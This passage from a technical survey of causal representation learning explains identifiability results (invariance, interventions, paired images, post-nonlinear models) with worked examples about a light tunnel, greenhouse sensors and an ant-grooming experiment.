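The method recovers whatever the two sensors share. If sensors 1 and 2 both responded to temperature and humidity, networks with two outputs would recover the two variables only as a block, mixed in an unknown way. If both sensors responded only to a comfort index that combines temperature and humidity, the method would recover the index. The set-up assumes that the shared quantity is a causal variable, which the method cannot check.

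### The invariance theorem

The general version of this argument replaces "the same value" with any property that stays fixed. Let A be a group of latent variables, and let ι (iota) be a rule that extracts the fixed property from them. For the sensors, ι returns the value itself, but for other kinds of data it might return a probability distribution.

The analyst has to know which datasets share the property, and there must be at least two of them. She doesn't need to know which latent variables belong to A or to write ι out in full, although the basic theorem assumes that she knows how many variables A contains. She then trains an encoder for each dataset and selects as many of its outputs as A has members. Write Ẑ¹ and Ẑ² for the selected outputs on two of the datasets. The encoders have to satisfy two constraints:

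- **Invariance:** ι(Ẑ¹) = ι(Ẑ²), so the selected outputs have the same fixed property in both datasets.
- **Sufficiency:** the selected outputs preserve all the information in the variables of A.

Yao and colleagues prove that any smooth encoders satisfying both constraints identify A as a block. If several groups of variables each have a fixed property, the method can recover all the groups at once.

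A solution exists because the true inverse of the mixing function satisfies both the invariance and sufficiency constraints. In any solution, invariance makes the selected outputs depend only on the variables in A, and sufficiency makes them retain all the information in those variables. They must therefore be an invertible function of the variables in A.

The step about invariance also requires that the property fail whenever the outputs also depend on a variable outside A. Yao and colleagues use the property "the first variable is greater than zero" to show why this is needed. In the light tunnel, the red and green brightnesses, R and G, are both positive, so an encoder that outputs R + G would preserve the property without isolating red.

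This condition is easier to meet when values stay fixed than when only distributions do. Suppose V₁ and V₂ are independent standard Gaussian variables, and two datasets differ only in the distribution of a third variable V₃, which is independent of both. The joint distribution of V₁ and V₂ stays fixed. Now let an encoder rotate the pair through an angle equal to V₃:

(V₁ cos V₃ − V₂ sin V₃, V₁ sin V₃ + V₂ cos V₃).

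As in factor analysis, rotating the pair by any angle leaves its distribution unchanged. The outputs therefore have the same distribution in both datasets, even though they now depend on V₃. If the encoder also gives V₃ as a third output, a decoder can reconstruct the observations perfectly. The theorem does not apply here because its condition fails. The greenhouse sensors rule out such a rotation because their outputs have to agree at every moment.

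For interventions, Yao and colleagues treat the condition as equivalent to a common assumption called interventional discrepancy, which requires the slope of the log density to differ between the old and new mechanisms at almost every value. But the change to V₃ in the rotation example can satisfy this assumption while the leak still goes undetected. This happens, for instance, if V₃ is Gaussian and its variance rises from 1 to 4. So interventional discrepancy is not always enough for the theorem to apply.

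The sufficiency constraint also matters in practice. Nobody can directly measure how much information the outputs contain about unknown variables, so methods use a substitute, such as reconstructing the input or predicting a hidden part of it. Li and colleagues, who describe CRL with a similar two-part formula, compared several of these substitutes on the CausalVerse benchmark and found that the benefit of a causal constraint depended strongly on the training task used with it.

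### What other kinds of data hold fixed

Yao and colleagues present 30 existing identification results as special cases of their framework. The results differ mainly in what stays fixed.

| Kind of data | What stays fixed | Example in the light tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| Paired views | The exact values of the shared variables | All the other settings, in photographs taken just before and after someone turns one polariser |
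| Interventions | The distribution of each variable that the target does not affect | Red, when the operators reprogram green |
| Time series | The rule by which untouched variables follow from the previous moment | A light that goes on fading at its usual rate while someone turns a polariser |
| Several prediction tasks | The variables that two tasks have in common | Green, if one task depends on red and green and another on green and a polariser angle |

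Some of these kinds of data sound more causal than they are. Researchers often call before-and-after pairs "counterfactual" data, but both photographs show something that really happened. The prediction tasks need only several sets of labels for the same images, with no intervention.

Interventions hold more than one property fixed. In the chain R → G → θ₁, reprogramming green leaves the distribution of red alone but changes that of the polariser angle. However, the angle has another property that survives, called its score, which is the slope of the log joint density as θ₁ varies. The log joint density is

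log p(r) + log p(g | r) + log p(θ₁ | g).

Only the last term contains θ₁, and the intervention on green does not change that term. In general, an intervention changes only the scores of the target and its parents.

Yao and colleagues combine the two properties to prove that one imperfect intervention on each variable is enough for element-wise identification, without restricting the form of the mechanisms or the mixing function. Von Kügelgen and colleagues had left this as a conjecture. For the three dials, the argument starts with θ₁, the last variable in the chain. Reprogramming θ₁ preserves the joint distribution of red and green, which identifies them as a block. Reprogramming red or green preserves the score of θ₁, which identifies θ₁ by itself. The analyst then sets θ₁ aside and repeats the argument with green at the end of the chain.

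This result does use causal knowledge, because the analyst must know the causal order of the targets in the different datasets. As the last section showed, a causal order is nearly as useful as the whole graph for predicting interventions. Yao and colleagues treat finding this order as a separate problem, and the methods they cite for this may need further assumptions about the mixing function, the causal model or the interventions. In the greenhouse, by contrast, the analyst needed to know only which sensors shared a variable.

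### A change with no causal meaning

To test whether interventions matter as such, Yao and colleagues simulated a chain Z₁ → Z₂ → Z₃ and altered it in a way that makes no causal sense. In the altered dataset, Z₂ took new random values unrelated to Z₁, but Z₃ went on responding to the old values of Z₂. They call this a "nintervention". Its joint density is

p(z₁) × p̃(z₂) × p(z₃ | z₂ᵒˡᵈ).

The tunnel's computer could similarly calculate a green setting by the usual rule, turn the polariser accordingly, and then send an unrelated number to the green light.

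A real intervention on Z₂ would normally have changed Z₃ too. Here Z₁ and Z₃ keep their distributions, so according to the theorem, an encoder can isolate them as a block. Yao and colleagues passed the variables through a nonlinear mixing function and trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. They also required two of the autoencoder's three internal coordinates to have the same distribution in the original and altered data.

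They scored these two coordinates by R², the share of a variable's variation that a prediction accounts for. Averaged over three versions of the altered distribution, the two coordinates together predicted Z₁ with an R² of 0.863 and Z₃ with 0.872, but Z₂ with only 0.065. A method developed for interventions thus found the variables although the change was not an intervention in the causal sense. An analyst who mistook the change for an intervention would recover the same block, but would wrongly conclude that Z₂ has no effect on Z₃.

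The simulation is a weak test of how well the method separates causes from their effects. In the original data, Z₁ affects Z₂ with a coefficient of only 0.02 and accounts for about 0.1% of Z₂'s variance, so the first arrow in the chain is almost absent. The second arrow is stronger, since Z₂ accounts for about 20% of Z₃'s variance. The scores also apply to the block as a whole, so they don't show that Z₁ or Z₃ had its own coordinate.

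R² is harder to interpret when the causal links between variables are strong. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* that R² measures how well one quantity predicts another, and a clean copy of a cause also predicts its effects. In one of their simulations, a well-trained representation of a single hidden variable had an R² of 0.998 for that variable, but also 0.75 and 0.80 for two others. When they deliberately mixed those two variables into the representation, its R² for them fell to 0.54 and 0.66, which made the contaminated representation look purer than the clean one.

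They propose a different test, which checks whether a learned coordinate still carries information about a variable once all the other true variables are known. The test counts mismatches with the intended pattern, which averaged 0.12 for the clean representation and 2.00 for the contaminated one.

### Variables that nothing holds fixed

The theorem does not cover variables outside every group with a fixed property, and Yao and colleagues prove in Proposition 3.2 that such variables are not identifiable in general. Suppose Z₁ has a fixed property in the data but Z₂ does not. A method could learn the coordinates Z₁ and Z₂ − Z₁, with a decoder that adds the first to the second before producing the observation. The model would reproduce the data exactly and recover Z₁ correctly, but its second coordinate would mix Z₁ and Z₂.

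Their Proposition 3.3 gives an exception when the encoder loses no information and the remaining variables are independent of the identified block. If Z₁ and Z₂ are independent, the mixture Z₂ − Z₁ is not independent of Z₁, so a method that requires independent coordinates will exclude it. The proof assumes that the remaining learned coordinates contain no information about the identified block, so in practice a method has to enforce this. Even that may not be enough when several variables remain. If two of them are independent standard Gaussians, a method can rotate the pair by an angle equal to Z₁, and the result is still independent of Z₁ but is no longer a function of those two variables alone.

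The exception is of limited use for causal systems because it requires the identified variables to be independent of the rest. It is most useful for time series. If variables affect one another only from one moment to the next, they are independent once the previous moment is known.

Yao and colleagues also cite Proposition 3.2 to explain why interventions on never-targeted variables are hard to handle. But a variable that nobody has targeted may still have a fixed property. Suppose the tunnel's operators only reprogram green. Red then keeps its distribution, so the theorem can identify it if the leakage condition holds, while green keeps neither its distribution nor its score. The proposition therefore limits which variables a method can find, and these need not be the ones that experimenters have targeted.

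All of this assumes the analyst knows which datasets share a property. In the greenhouse, this knowledge comes from how the sensors work. In a laboratory, it usually comes from records of what the experimenters did, so it may be causal knowledge in practice even though the theorem doesn't require it to be. If someone pools images from several unrecorded interventions, the analyst has no separate datasets to compare. Yao and colleagues describe recovering such groupings automatically as a new frontier for research.

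### When a causal invariance is not enough

Bing, Wahl and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* that "invariance alone is insufficient to identify latent causal variables", which seems to contradict the theorem. They studied a specifically causal invariance, the modularity assumption from the last section, which states that a variable's mechanism stays the same when someone intervenes on its causes.

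In their set-up, hidden variables Z cause a visible target Y, and the analyst also sees X, an invertible transformation of Z. Each environment comes from a perfect intervention that holds some hidden variables constant, but never Y. The analyst looks for a representation of X and a predictor of Y that together minimize the worst-case error across environments.

If Z were visible, this approach would succeed. Suppose the environments include interventions that set all the variables in Z to every possible combination of values. Any predictor that differs from the true mechanism must be wrong at some combination, and one of the interventions will reveal the error. The true mechanism is therefore the only solution.

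When Z is hidden, the same argument fixes only the complete route from X to Y. Let g⁻¹ be the function that recovers Z from X, and let f be the function that predicts Y from Z. For any invertible map Ψ,

f ∘ g⁻¹ = (f ∘ Ψ⁻¹) ∘ (Ψ ∘ g⁻¹).

The representation can thus scramble the hidden variables with Ψ, as long as the predictor unscrambles them. Suppose a light meter in the tunnel reads R + G plus noise. A model could use the coordinates R + G and R − G and predict the reading from the first. If the operators set red to 100 and green to 50, the model correctly predicts a reading of 150. Its predictions are also correct under every other intervention on the two lights, although neither coordinate matches a dial.

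Bing and colleagues also show that assuming a linear mechanism does not solve the problem. If Y is Z₁ plus noise, requiring the predictor to be linear constrains the coordinate for Z₁, but a model can still replace Z₂ with its cube. One target constrains only one direction in the space of hidden variables, so the analyst would need a separate constraint for each dimension, perhaps by using at least as many targets as hidden variables.

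The two papers do not conflict. The theorem of Yao and colleagues requires a property that fails when other variables are mixed in, whereas Y can still be predicted after any invertible mixing. Bing and colleagues also aim to recover each variable up to order and scale, while the theorem guarantees only blocks of variables. A representation that is correct up to an arbitrary invertible map Ψ identifies all the hidden variables as one large block, which is consistent with both results. A causal invariance can therefore fail to separate the variables, even though the non-causal invariance of the greenhouse sensors does separate them.

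### Estimating a treatment effect from ant videos

Yao and colleagues also applied their approach to ISTAnt, a dataset from a real experiment described in *Smoke and Mirrors in Causal Downstream Tasks* (2024). Cadei, Lindorfer and colleagues filmed garden ants in groups of three. They put one of two types of microparticle, chosen at random, on one ant in each group and recorded how much the other two groomed it. The aim is to estimate how the type of particle affects grooming when people have labelled only some of the video frames and a neural network labels the rest.

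Existing CRL methods did not suit this problem. Interventional methods would have required the biologists to intervene on the grooming itself. Multiview methods needed pairs of frames known to show the same behaviour, which the biologists could construct only if they already had the labels. Cadei and colleagues therefore fine-tuned 6,480 ordinary image-recognition networks.

They found that accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of the estimated effect. Suppose a network labels 95% of frames correctly, the two treatment groups are the same size, and every mistake is a false report of grooming in the first group. The network then overestimates grooming in that group by 10 percentage points, and its estimate of the difference between the groups is wrong by the same amount. If the same false reports were spread evenly over both groups, they would cancel out in the difference.

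The relation between an image and the behaviour it shows should be the same in every video, and Yao and colleagues used this to try to make the mistakes more even. They used an existing training method, V-REx, which penalises differences in the network's error between videos. They varied the weight of this penalty from 0 to 10,000 and trained 20 networks at each setting.

When the labels came from only some of the videos, ordinary training gave an average relative bias of 100%, so the error was as large as the true treatment effect. With a penalty weight of 100, the bias fell to 20%. Much larger weights made the results worse, because the networks then lost too much information in equalising their errors.

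A later analysis of 2,400 models supports the idea that leakage causes the bias. Yao, Huang and colleagues applied their contamination test to these models. Among models with more than 80% accuracy, those that passed had significantly less biased estimates of the treatment effect than those that failed one part of the test (p = 0.0047).

These results show that invariance can be useful on real data, but they do not directly test the theorem. The theorem does not cover discrete variables, and the networks classified each frame as grooming or not grooming. Yao and colleagues also list no identification guarantee for V-REx. In addition, the human labels specified which variable to find and on what scale. Without them, a method might recover only an unknown nonlinear function of grooming intensity, such as its cube. Yao, Huang and colleagues note that such a representation is enough to adjust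 for a common cause, but not to measure an average effect when the treatment or the outcome is hidden.

ISTAnt also provides limited evidence about causal graphs, because the study did not require learning one. Random assignment guaranteed that grooming did not influence the treatment and that the two had no common cause, so the difference in grooming between the groups was the causal effect. The study did not test predictions of unseen interventions either, because the trial had already applied both treatments.

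## What more must be assumed to learn the graph?

The greenhouse analyst from the last section has one network that outputs the temperature and another that outputs the humidity, each on an unknown scale. She still can't tell whether the heaters dry the air or the misting system cools the greenhouse. To find out, she could check which variables are independent, assume something about the form of the equations, or intervene. Each approach needs assumptions that she didn't need to find the variables, and each in its basic form assumes there are no hidden common causes. CRL methods usually face a harder task than hers, because they have to learn the variables and the graph from the same data.

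### Patterns of independence

This approach does not require knowing the variables' scale. If two quantities are independent, so are their cubes and their logarithms, so variables identified element-wise have exactly the same conditional independences as the true ones. The scale affects only the choice of statistical test. Tests based on partial correlation suit jointly Gaussian variables, as Ni explains, while nonlinear relations between continuous variables need alternatives such as kernel tests. The cube of a Gaussian variable is not Gaussian, so partial correlations could be misleading.

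The PC algorithm starts with a link between every pair of variables. It removes a link when the two variables are independent given some set of the others. It then looks for colliders, where arrows from two unlinked causes meet at an effect. Suppose the operators of the light tunnel set red and green independently and make the polariser angle rise with both. Red and green are independent overall, but among photographs with the same angle, a brighter red goes with a dimmer green. Only arrows from both lights into the angle explain this pattern, so PC can orient both links.

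The chain R → G → θ₁ has no collider, so PC returns its links without directions. Two graphs belong to the same Markov equivalence class exactly when they have the same links and the same colliders of this kind. The greenhouse has only two variables, so it can't contain a collider, and the analyst learns that temperature and humidity are linked but not in which direction.

Even this much depends on faithfulness, and finite data require a stronger version of this assumption, because a near-cancellation between two causal routes is almost as easy to miss as an exact one. Ni notes that finite-sample guarantees therefore often require every relevant association to exceed some minimum size.

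### Equations that survive an unknown scale

Restricting the form of the equations can determine the direction of arrows that independence tests cannot. The best-known example is the linear non-Gaussian acyclic model (LiNGAM). Suppose the temperature T is +1 or −1 at random, in suitable units, and the humidity is H := −T + N, where the independent noise N is also +1 or −1. If we predict H from T, the error is N, which is independent of T. If we predict T from H, the best straight line is −H/2, and the error is T + H/2. This error is 0 when H is 2 or −2, but 1 or −1 when H is 0, so it depends on H even though the two are uncorrelated. Therefore, only the arrow T → H gives a linear model with independent noise.

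Ni traces this asymmetry to the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. If two weighted sums of the same independent variables are independent of each other, then every variable that appears in both sums must be Gaussian. H and the backward error both contain T and N, so they can be independent only if T and N are Gaussian. In that case both directions fit equally well, as they did for models A and B earlier.

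Unfortunately, LiNGAM needs the variables in units that make the equations linear. If the analyst's network outputs the cube of the humidity, the relation with temperature is no longer a straight line plus noise. Yao and colleagues therefore turn to a broader class, the post-nonlinear model, in which each variable has the form

Vᵢ := γᵢ(mᵢ(PAᵢ) + Uᵢ).

The function mᵢ combines the parents, and an invertible function γᵢ distorts the sum of the result and the noise Uᵢ. Now suppose that a method has learned Zᵢ = hᵢ(Vᵢ) for every variable, with each hᵢ invertible and unknown. Substituting gives

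Zᵢ = hᵢ(γᵢ(m̃ᵢ(Z_pa(i)) + Uᵢ)),

where Z_pa(i) stands for the learned versions of the parents, and m̃ᵢ first restores their true scales and then applies mᵢ. The outer function hᵢ ∘ γᵢ is again an invertible function of one number. The learned variables therefore follow a post-nonlinear model with the same parents and the same noises. For example, if the networks output Z₁ = exp(T) and Z₂ = H³, then Z₂ = (−log Z₁ + N)³.

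In 2009, Zhang and Hyvärinen worked out when the causal direction between two variables can be identified in a post-nonlinear model. It cannot be identified if the equations are linear and the noise is Gaussian. Because the scale is unknown, the same is true of any two variables that become jointly Gaussian after we rescale each one separately.

Some exceptions involve no Gaussian variables at all. Let A and B be independent waiting times with the same exponential distribution, and let V₁ := −log A and V₂ := V₁ + log B. This is a linear model with independent noise. But V₂ is the logarithm of B/A, and the ratio of two such waiting times is independent of their sum. We can therefore also write

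V₁ = log(1 + exp(V₂)) − log(A + B),

which is a valid model in the opposite direction, with −log(A + B) as its independent noise. LiNGAM would still choose the original direction, because it allows only straight lines, but the post-nonlinear class admits both. This kind of failure requires a precise match between the noise and the mechanism.

Other restrictions can fail when the variables are rescaled. If every noise term in a linear Gaussian system has the same variance, the graph is identifiable because variance accumulates from causes to effects. In a three-variable chain with coefficients of 1 and noise variances of 1, the variables have variances of 1, 2 and 3 in causal order. Halving the last variable reduces its variance to 0.75, so a method that takes the variable with the lowest variance as the first cause would choose it by mistake. CRL can rarely use this argument because it rarely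 fixes the variables' units.

The post-nonlinear class is also narrower than it may appear. Yao and colleagues write that it includes location-scale models, meaning models where γᵢ is a straight line. Ni uses the same name for models in which the cause also changes the size of the noise, such as Y = f(X) + s(X)·ε, and these do not generally have the post-nonlinear form. If heating the greenhouse made the humidity more erratic as well as lower, the analyst might find dependent residuals in both directions. That would be a sign that something was wrong, although a poorly fitted regression can also produce dependent residuals.

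### Interventions on variables already found

An experiment can show the direction of the arrow between two known variables without any assumed restrictions on the equations. If the analyst varies the humidity at random and the temperature does not respond, the arrow must run from temperature to humidity. Von Kügelgen and colleagues note that one intervention is enough to determine the direction for any two observed variables that have no common cause.

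With more variables, the analyst could intervene on each in turn and record which others change. If no effects cancel, this reveals each variable's descendants, but it doesn't separate direct effects from indirect ones. In the tunnel, reprogramming red changes the polariser angle whether red affects it directly or only through green. *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions* (Zhang, Squires and colleagues, 2023) cites an older result that, even when every variable is visible, such changes determine only the transitive closure, the graph with an arrow from each variable to each of its descendants. To find out whether the arrow from red to the angle should be removed, the analyst can check whether the two are independent given green, which again relies on faithfulness.

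### Why a hidden pair is harder

So far, the analyst has known her variables before searching for the arrows between them. A method that has to learn both the variables and the arrows can also change the variables to fit the wrong graph. For example, the model in the first section replaced the three dials with their independent noises. Von Kügelgen and colleagues call this the "spurious ICA solution", after independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for hidden variables that are independent of one another.

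Running all the structural equations on the noises U gives V = F(U), so X = f(V) = f(F(U)). A model can therefore use the noises as its variables, f ∘ F as its decoder, and a graph with no arrows. Neither approach that uses undisturbed data would reject this solution. The empty graph is faithful to the noises because they are independent, and the equation Zᵢ := Uᵢ fits the post-nonlinear form. In the nonparametric case, undisturbed data do not even identify the noises, because nonlinear ICA has many solutions.

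A single intervention may not help either. Let V₁ be a standard Gaussian variable and V₂ := V₁ + U₂, where U₂ is independent standard Gaussian noise. Suppose an intervention raises the mean of V₁ from 0 to 1. If we could see both variables, we would notice the mean of V₂ rise too and draw the arrow V₁ → V₂. If we see only an unknown mixture of them, we could instead use the coordinates V₁ and V₂ − V₁. The second coordinate equals U₂, which the intervention doesn't affect. A model with no arrow and an intervention on its first coordinate therefore perfectly fits the data from before and after the intervention.

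Zhang and colleagues use the same two variables to show that adding another intervention can still leave the arrow undetermined. This time the experimenter adds 1 to V₂ but leaves its dependence on V₁ in place, which gives the following means.

| Dataset | Mean of V₁ | Mean of V₂ | Mean of V₂ − V₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intervention on V₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Intervention on V₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

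An analyst who uses the coordinates V₁ and V₂ sees one intervention move both variables and the other move only V₂. She correctly concludes that V₁ causes V₂. A second analyst, who uses V₂ and V₂ − V₁, sees the same pattern but with the interventions swapped. The intervention on V₂ moves both of his coordinates, and the intervention on V₁ moves only V₂, so he concludes that V₂ − V₁ causes V₂.

His model fits the data exactly as well as the true one. V₂ − V₁ is a standard Gaussian variable, and V₂ is the sum of V₂ − V₁ and an independent standard Gaussian, V₁. Each experiment changes exactly one of his mechanisms. But he mistakes the experiment on the true cause for one on the effect, and his arrow points the wrong way. More data of the same kind would not reveal the mistake.

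A perfect intervention on V₂ would reveal it. Suppose the experimenter draws V₂ from a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 1, regardless of V₁. The coordinate V₂ − V₁ then has variance 2 instead of 1, and the slope of the best prediction of V₂ from V₂ − V₁ falls from 1 to 1/2. In the rival's coordinates, this one experiment has changed both mechanisms. If he knows that each experiment targets a single variable, he has to give up those coordinates.

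### One or two perfect interventions on each variable

Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that, for two latent variables, undisturbed data and one perfect intervention on each variable are enough to identify the variables and the graph. The mechanisms can be nonlinear, and the mixing function can be any smooth, invertible function. The analyst must know which dataset is undisturbed but doesn't need to know which variable each intervention targeted.

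The proof divides the density of one dataset by that of another. The mixing function is the same in every dataset, so it cancels. If the experimenter changed only the distribution of V₁, the ratio is p̃₁(v₁)/p₁(v₁), which depends only on V₁. If the learned model attributes this intervention to its first coordinate, Z₁, the same ratio must also depend only on Z₁, so Z₁ can't contain any of V₂. This step requires the ratio to have a nonzero slope everywhere, because Z₁ could still depend on V₂ where the ratio is flat.

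The perfect intervention on V₂ rules out mixing in the other direction. It makes V₂ independent of V₁, and the learned model must likewise make Z₂ independent of Z₁. A coordinate such as V₂ + V₁ would still depend on V₁. Once each coordinate matches one variable, faithfulness determines the graph.

The learned model might still exchange the two interventions, as the rival analyst did. To exclude this, von Kügelgen and colleagues add a "genericity" condition. It concerns the ratio of the new to the old density of V₂,

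r = p̃₂(v₂) / p₂(v₂ | v₁).

The distribution of r must differ between the undisturbed data and the data with an intervention on V₁. In the Gaussian example, this assumption fails if one intervention moves the mean of V₁ from 0 to 2 and the other draws V₂ from a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 1. The undisturbed data and the data with the intervention on V₁ are then mirror images around 1, so r has the same distribution in both. If the mean of V₁ moved to 1.9 instead, the distributions of r would differ. The assumption is mild in the sense that a small change like this is enough to satisfy it, but an analyst who can't see V₁ and V₂ can't check it directly.

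For n variables, there are n! − 1 ways to misassign the interventions, or 119 for the five settings of the tunnel. Von Kügelgen and colleagues conjecture that one perfect intervention per variable is still enough under suitable genericity conditions, but their theorem for more than two variables uses two per variable.

The two interventions on a variable must give it different distributions, and the analyst must know which datasets form a pair. For example, a laboratory might know that two datasets came from the same apparatus at different settings, but not which hidden variable the apparatus controls. Suppose green is drawn at random around 80 in one dataset and around 120 in another. The two densities are otherwise the same, including the mechanisms of red and the polariser, so their ratio depends only on green. This isolates green without any undisturbed data. Repeating the comparison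 for each pair identifies every variable element-wise.

The same datasets then determine the arrows. If green affects the polariser directly, the two remain dependent in the data where someone set green at random. A learned graph without that arrow would imply that they are independent once we know the polariser's other parents, which contradicts faithfulness. The theorem also assumes that the analyst knows the number of latent variables.

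The result doesn't determine each variable's scale, so the model can't predict the exact outcome of an intervention in physical units. It does determine the strength of each arrow, if we measure strength by how much the joint distribution changes when we cut the arrow. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that this quantity is the same in every solution that is correct under their definition.

### Pairs and targets that nobody recorded

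Having to know which two datasets come from interventions on the same variable is a burden, and *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning* (Varıcı, Acartürk and colleagues, 2024) removes it. The paper also uses two perfect interventions on each variable. Because the analyst doesn't know how the datasets pair up, she also needs data collected without any intervention. The theorem does not assume faithfulness.

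Their method compares scores, the slopes of the log density described in the last section. Two different perfect interventions on the same variable produce datasets that differ only in that variable's score, so the method searches for an encoder under which the scores of each pair of datasets differ in a single coordinate. When the pairs are unknown, it tries every possible pairing, and Varıcı and colleagues prove that no solution meets all their constraints if the pairing is wrong. The search takes a lot of computation, since there are 120 pairings for five variables and 40,320 for eight.

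Changes in the scores also reveal a variable's direct causes, unlike changes in its own distribution. When someone reprograms the polariser, only the term log p(θ₁ | g) in the log density changes. This term contains θ₁ and g, so the scores of the polariser and of green change, but the score of red does not. Comparing the intervened data with the undisturbed data therefore shows that green is a parent of the polariser and red is not. The method can thus recover the exact graph without testing for independence. Without undisturbed data, the guarantee for the graph requires known pairs, additive noise and a weaker form of faithfulness.

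Many real interventions affect several variables at once. For example, a genetic edit aimed at one gene may disturb others, and researchers may not know which. *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions* (Varici, Acartürk and colleagues, 2024) handles this case when the mixing function is linear, and it allows nonlinear mechanisms.

Suppose one dataset comes from an intervention on red and green, another from one on red and the polariser, and a third from one on green and the polariser. Each intervention changes the score by the sum of the changes that its targets would cause separately. If we add the changes in the first two datasets and subtract the change in the third, green and the polariser cancel, leaving twice the change caused by intervening on red alone. The analyst doesn't know the targets, so she has to search for combinations that isolate one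 variable. The sets of targets must be varied enough to make such combinations possible, which requires at least as many intervened datasets as variables.

With perfect interventions, additive noise and some regularity conditions, the data identify the variables up to order and scale. They also identify the exact graph under the same weaker form of faithfulness. With imperfect interventions, Varici and colleagues recover only the graph's transitive closure, and each learned variable may be a mixture of the true variable and its ancestors.

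If the causal equations are linear too, far fewer datasets can be enough. *Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) proves that the number can grow with the logarithm of the number of variables. Each intervention holds an unknown group of variables constant. For every ordered pair of variables, some intervention must target the first but not the second. For 100 variables, nine intervened datasets can satisfy this requirement, whereas single-variable interventions would require about 100. The noise must also come at two levels, and the ratio between them must differ from variable to variable.

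Under these conditions, the data identify the graph, the variables, the mixing function and the targets. Lee and colleagues point out that a logarithmic number of interventions is necessary even when the variables are visible and the targets are known. So in this linear setting, hiding the variables doesn't change how fast the required number of interventions grows.

### Photographs before and after an intervention

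All the interventional theorems so far compare separate datasets. *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues, 2022) instead assumes that each observation is a pair of images, one from before an intervention and one from after. The noise terms of the variables not intervened on stay the same within a pair. The pairs don't need to be labeled or sorted by target, but the data must include perfect interventions on each individual variable and some pairs with no intervention.

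If two models of this kind produce the same distribution of pairs, they have the same variables, up to order and scale, and the same graph. The theorem assumes faithfulness, an invertible decoder, and mechanisms that let us compute each variable's noise from the variable and its parents.

The pairs don't need labels because interventions on different targets produce pairs that lie on different surfaces. In the tunnel with three dials, the settings before the intervention are three free numbers. The intervention adds only one more, the new value of its target, because the old noises and the causal equations determine everything else. The pairs for each target therefore lie on a four-dimensional surface inside a six-dimensional space. In any learned model, the interventions must correspond one to one with these surfaces.

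Perfect interventions then separate the variables. The target's new value is independent of the whole system's previous state, so the corresponding learned coordinate must be too. Brehmer and colleagues show that this coordinate therefore cannot mix the target with other variables. Once the learned coordinates match the causal variables, each intervention's effects on the rest of the system determine the graph's arrows.

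In practice, a learning algorithm still has to find this solution. Brehmer and colleagues note that it is hard to learn the variables without the graph and the graph without the variables. When they trained models with an explicit graph, training could settle on the wrong graph. They therefore built another model whose hidden coordinates are the noises, as in the spurious ICA solution, but which also learns functions from the noises to the causal variables. The pairs of images constrain these functions, because an intervened variable's new value must be independent of the old noises. The functions contain the graph implicitly, and a separate step can extract it after training.

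In some fields, researchers can't collect such pairs. Sequencing a single cell's RNA often destroys the cell, so a biologist can't measure the same cell before and after a genetic change. Zhang and colleagues work with unpaired data for this reason.

### Imperfect interventions

The theorems of Zhang and colleagues allow soft interventions with unknown targets, provided that each latent variable is targeted at least once. However, they require the mixing function to be a polynomial that satisfies a rank condition. If the values of the latent variables also fill some region of space, data collected without interventions determine the number of latent variables and identify them up to an invertible linear transformation. These data don't narrow down the graph, because any graph can explain them after a suitable linear mixing.

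We have to learn the rest from interventions, but their effects can cancel out. In the coordinate V₂ − V₁, the change in V₁ did affect V₂, but subtracting V₁ cancelled the effect. Zhang and colleagues exclude such cases with an assumption called linear interventional faithfulness. Roughly, an intervention must change its target and the target's most upstream children in a way that we can't cancel by adding multiples of variables that aren't descendants of the target. For the children, these variables include the target itself.

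Nonlinear effects often satisfy this condition. Suppose that, given V₁, V₂ is Gaussian with mean V₁², and an intervention raises the variance of V₁ from 1 to 4 while its mean stays at 0. The mean of V₂ then rises from 1 to 4. Adding any multiple of V₁ to V₂ does not change this shift, because the mean of V₁ is 0 in both datasets.

Under this assumption, Theorem 1 of Zhang and colleagues shows that we can recover the transitive closure and identify which interventions share a target. In the simplest case, with one intervention on each variable, the method looks for a linear combination of the coordinates whose distribution changes in only one of the intervened datasets. Only a variable without parents qualifies, because any combination that includes a downstream variable also changes when a variable upstream of it is intervened on. The method then sets that variable aside and looks for the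 next one.

The transitive closure may contain arrows that the true graph lacks, and linear mixing makes it hard to tell which. In another of their examples, all three variables have Gaussian noise with variance 1. V₁ has mean 0, V₂ has mean V₁², and V₃ has mean (V₁ + V₂)². The true graph has arrows from V₁ to V₂, from V₁ to V₃ and from V₂ to V₃. Replacing V₂ with the coordinate V₁ + V₂ removes the arrow from V₁ to V₃, because V₃ depends only on the new coordinate. If each intervention doubles the noise variance of one variable, it still changes only one mechanism in the new model, so both graphs explain all the data.

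If we could observe the variables, we would see that V₁ and V₃ remain dependent given V₂, and we would keep the arrow. For hidden variables, Zhang and colleagues need Assumption 3, which requires that no linear adjustment of this kind can make a true arrow vanish. Their Theorem 2 then shows that the exact graph can be recovered. When the links of the graph form a tree, as they do in a chain, Assumption 3 follows from linear interventional faithfulness under mild conditions. In denser graphs it is a substantial extra assumption. The proof suggests choosing the graph with the fewest arrows among those that fit the data, but this rule would pick the wrong graph in the example with (V₁ + V₂)².

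Learning the exact graph does not guarantee identifying the variables. In the graph V₁ → V₂, a soft intervention on V₂ allows any dependence on V₁, so replacing V₂ with V₂ + V₁ gives another valid model with the same graph and intervention targets. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the variables can't be identified element-wise from their data, although the model can still predict new combinations of interventions. In a comparison table, Varıcı and colleagues nevertheless list this result as recovering the variables.

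The same counterexample contradicts the corollary of Yao and colleagues, described in the last section, that one imperfect intervention on each variable identifies the variables element-wise. The corollary relies on two properties. An intervention on V₂ preserves the distribution of V₁, and an intervention on V₁ preserves the score of V₂. But if we use V₂ + V₁ as the second coordinate, an intervention on V₁ preserves its score too. The general theorem requires such a property to fail under mixing, and this one doesn't, so the corollary can't hold for soft interventions in general. The counterexample doesn't affect the conjecture of von Kügelgen and colleagues, which concerns perfect interventions.

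*Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) similarly proves that the full graph can be recovered when the latent variables have additive noise, but each learned variable may still mix the true variable with some of that variable's parents.

### Data, assumptions and results compared

The table leaves out routine smoothness and invertibility conditions. "Exact" means exact up to the names of the variables.

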